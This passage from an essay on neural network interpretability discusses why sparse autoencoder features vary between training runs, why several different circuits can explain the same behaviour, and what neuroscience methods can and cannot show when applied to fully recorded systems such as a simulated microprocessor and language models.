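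Despite these weaknesses, the experiment shows that analysis can make a neuron appear to serve several functions even when every activation is exact. A neuron that detects the word "bank" has one function, but it appears to have two when the observer sorts the inputs by meaning. Calling a sorting procedure an address procedure is a related mistake.

### Features that depend on the autoencoder

Researchers also have to choose which units to describe. The architecture fixes the neurons and heads, but many prefer to study the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. If a model had a single correct list of features and autoencoders could find it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should produce the same list.

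*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, trained on one feedforward layer of Pythia 160M. Both received the same text in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. An algorithm paired each feature in one with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A pair counted as shared if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both in the weights that detect the feature and in those that write it back. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

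Perhaps the model has more features than one autoencoder can hold, and each autoencoder finds a different sample of them. Some features must be much easier to find than others, and many may be peculiar to one training run. If all features were equally easy to find, each further autoencoder would have a 42% chance of containing any given one, and the probability that eight others all missed it would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. But when Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

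The features without a counterpart were often still interpretable. For example, one autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The algorithm paired it with a feature for one or a few characters inside longer words.

The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased as the autoencoders grew. Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, and earlier researchers had reported over 90% overlap for small L1 autoencoders on GPT-2. Barez and colleagues list instability across random starting weights among the method's failure modes. Agreement would not prove the features correct, since a method can make the same mistake every time.

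A definitive list of features would also have to be complete and contain only indivisible items. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested both requirements, mainly on GPT-2 small. They added features from an autoencoder with 1,536 features, one at a time, to one with 768. Some made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller autoencoder already had. Others improved it, so the smaller list was incomplete. One feature with no counterpart in the smaller autoencoder responded to the phrase "make sure".

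Larger autoencoders are more complete, but their features may be combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and needs only one. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time, so it favours the nine combinations even though they add no information.

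Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 existing features. It divided a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to choose the matching feature from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so the descriptions left a lot out.

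The number of uses a neuron appears to have depends on the size of the autoencoder. A neuron that is active for everything blue responds to one feature in the small autoencoder and to three in the larger one, for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles. Like Anderson's count of domains, this count depends on the researcher's choice of units, so it is useful only for comparisons that use the same units.

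No amount of recording can settle some of these choices. If two features always occur together at the same strength, the activations show only the sum of their directions. A sum of (2, 2) could come from (2, 0) and (0, 2), or from (1, 2) and (1, 0). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a method trained only to reconstruct activations can't reliably separate such features without further assumptions.

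Autoencoders can still be informative, because similarity measures applied to neurons can miss features that two networks share. Suppose two networks represent the same 1,000 independent features with 100 neurons each, but in unrelated random directions. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculate that two standard measures applied to the neurons would score their similarity at only about 0.1, where 1 means a perfect match. Two networks that share fewer features can score higher if they have more neurons.

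Comparing the features that autoencoders recovered from simulated networks of this kind revealed much of the hidden similarity. Autoencoder features also matched better than raw activations in trained vision and language models. This is some evidence that autoencoders recover real structure, though it doesn't show that their features are the only correct way to describe a model.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

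The search for circuits has a similar problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed the function perfectly. To explain a circuit, they assigned a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", to each of its neurons. On average, about 536 assignments were consistent with a circuit's activations.

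Ambiguity grew with network size. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. The number fell when a network had to learn several logical functions at once, at least up to four functions. The researchers had expected this, because a network with more to do should use its components more efficiently. If the same is true of larger models, a component with many uses may have a less ambiguous role, because an explanation has to fit all of them.

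These networks are very small and are not transformers. Their circuits also only had to give the right answers, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses an example to show why this is a weak requirement. Two components, A and B, each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If we fix B at 0, A alone reproduces the behaviour, and B alone does so if we fix A at 0. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size.

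Intervening on a single component resolves the ambiguity. If the input is 0 and we set B to 1, the full network outputs 1, but a circuit that contains only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the results of all such interventions. Several different sets of components can therefore each be enough for a task, even if there is only one correct account of what each component contributes.

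Larger models also have alternative circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests on trained language models from three families. The researchers took groups of neurons that were sufficient for an answer and tested every subset of each group. Some answers had more than one sufficient group, and alternatives were more common when the model was unsure of its answer.

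Researchers disagree about whether alternative circuits are different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) changed the statistics of the inputs but kept the task the same, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The resulting circuits had different components but were functionally interchangeable, so a component that appears in the circuit for only one kind of input may not be a specialist for that input. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Both results could be correct, because the two papers varied different things.

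A circuit can change substantially when the examples used to find it are replaced with others of equivalent meaning. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a way to guarantee that a circuit stays stable. A stable circuit would be easier for other researchers to confirm, but it could still be one of several that explain the same behavior.

Proving that a circuit is as small as possible is also much harder than proving that it is enough. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) explains that a single example proves that a circuit of a given size is enough, but proving that no smaller circuit is enough requires ruling out all the smaller ones. For a circuit of four of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, that means ruling out 497,784 groups of one to three heads.

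Alternative circuits make it harder to measure how much two tasks share. Suppose each task needs one head of its own and either head A or head B. Researchers studying the same model could find A in both circuits and report one shared head, or find A in one circuit and B in the other and report none. The 78% overlap between the two GPT-2 circuits in Merullo's experiment may therefore depend partly on which sufficient circuits the researchers found, though their interventions on the shared heads are stronger evidence of sharing.

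### Neuroscience methods on fully recorded systems

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested several neuroscience methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor with 3,510 transistors, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had the full wiring diagram and could record every transistor.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports that disabling single transistors in a simulated chip sometimes stopped only one of the video games it ran. Each transistor is a switch in a circuit that does something basic, such as adding two numbers, and the game depends on that circuit. A neuroscientist who treated these results like brain lesion data might wrongly infer that some transistors were specialised for Donkey Kong. Other standard neuroscience analyses also found patterns in the data without revealing how the chip processes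 information.

In Anderson's terms, the lesions revealed a use of the transistor but not its working. The same can happen in a transformer. If removing a neuron harms only translation, the neuron may perform an operation that isn't specific to translation but that no other tested task needed. However, the chip's engineered design is very different from a brain's structure, so a method that fails on the chip might still work on neurons.

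Lindsay therefore proposes testing the methods on artificial neural networks, whose units add up weighted inputs in parallel, roughly as neurons do. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network solves its task, and she considers this an advantage because researchers who already know the answer may steer the analysis towards it. Researchers would check a method's result by running a new experiment on the network.

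Suppose a network has learned to recognise handwritten digits in images with different kinds of visual noise. If an analysis appears to separate the activity for digits from the activity for noise, researchers could remove the noise part and see whether recognition improves. Lindsay would grade each method on whether it produces nothing interpretable, an intuition too vague to test, a testable prediction that fails, or a prediction that an experiment confirms. Some methods don't suit this procedure. For example, most artificial networks have no random noise, so researchers would have to add some to study noise correlations, and their choice of noise would affect the results.

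Earlier work on artificial networks had already cast doubt on the importance of neurons that respond strongly to one kind of stimulus, which neuroscientists have long paid special attention to. According to Lindsay, this selectivity matters much less to an artificial network's performance than that attention would suggest, and strong selectivity can even go with worse performance. Counting selective neurons is therefore a poor way to tell which neurons a task depends on.

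In 2024, Badr AlKhamissi and co-workers came close to running Lindsay's test on the language localiser. They compared the responses of units in 18 language models to sentences and to strings of nonwords, as researchers do with people in a scanner. Removing the units that most preferred sentences severely damaged performance on language tasks, but removing the same number of random units did not. The intervention confirmed a prediction based on the localiser, which would earn Lindsay's highest grade.

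This result shows that a localiser can find units that matter for language, which a scan alone can't establish. It doesn't show that those units form a separate language system. A localiser that selects a fixed percentage of units will always find some, even in a network where selectivity varies smoothly from unit to unit. The units that matter for language may also matter for arithmetic or reasoning, so researchers have to test those abilities after removing the same units. Because language models receive every task as text, a loss of language is hard to separate from a loss of those other abilities.

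AlKhamissi and co-workers also tried localisers for reasoning and for thinking about other people's minds. They found specialised units in some models, but the models differed substantially. This variation supports the method, because a test that found specialisation everywhere would be uninformative. It also means a result from one transformer may not hold for another, even when both can perform the task.

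The choice of unit affects localisers too. If the units are coordinates of the residual stream, a localiser would select different ones in a rotated version of the same model. The rotation doesn't change the feedforward neurons, so a localiser applied to them is more comparable to one applied to brain tissue.
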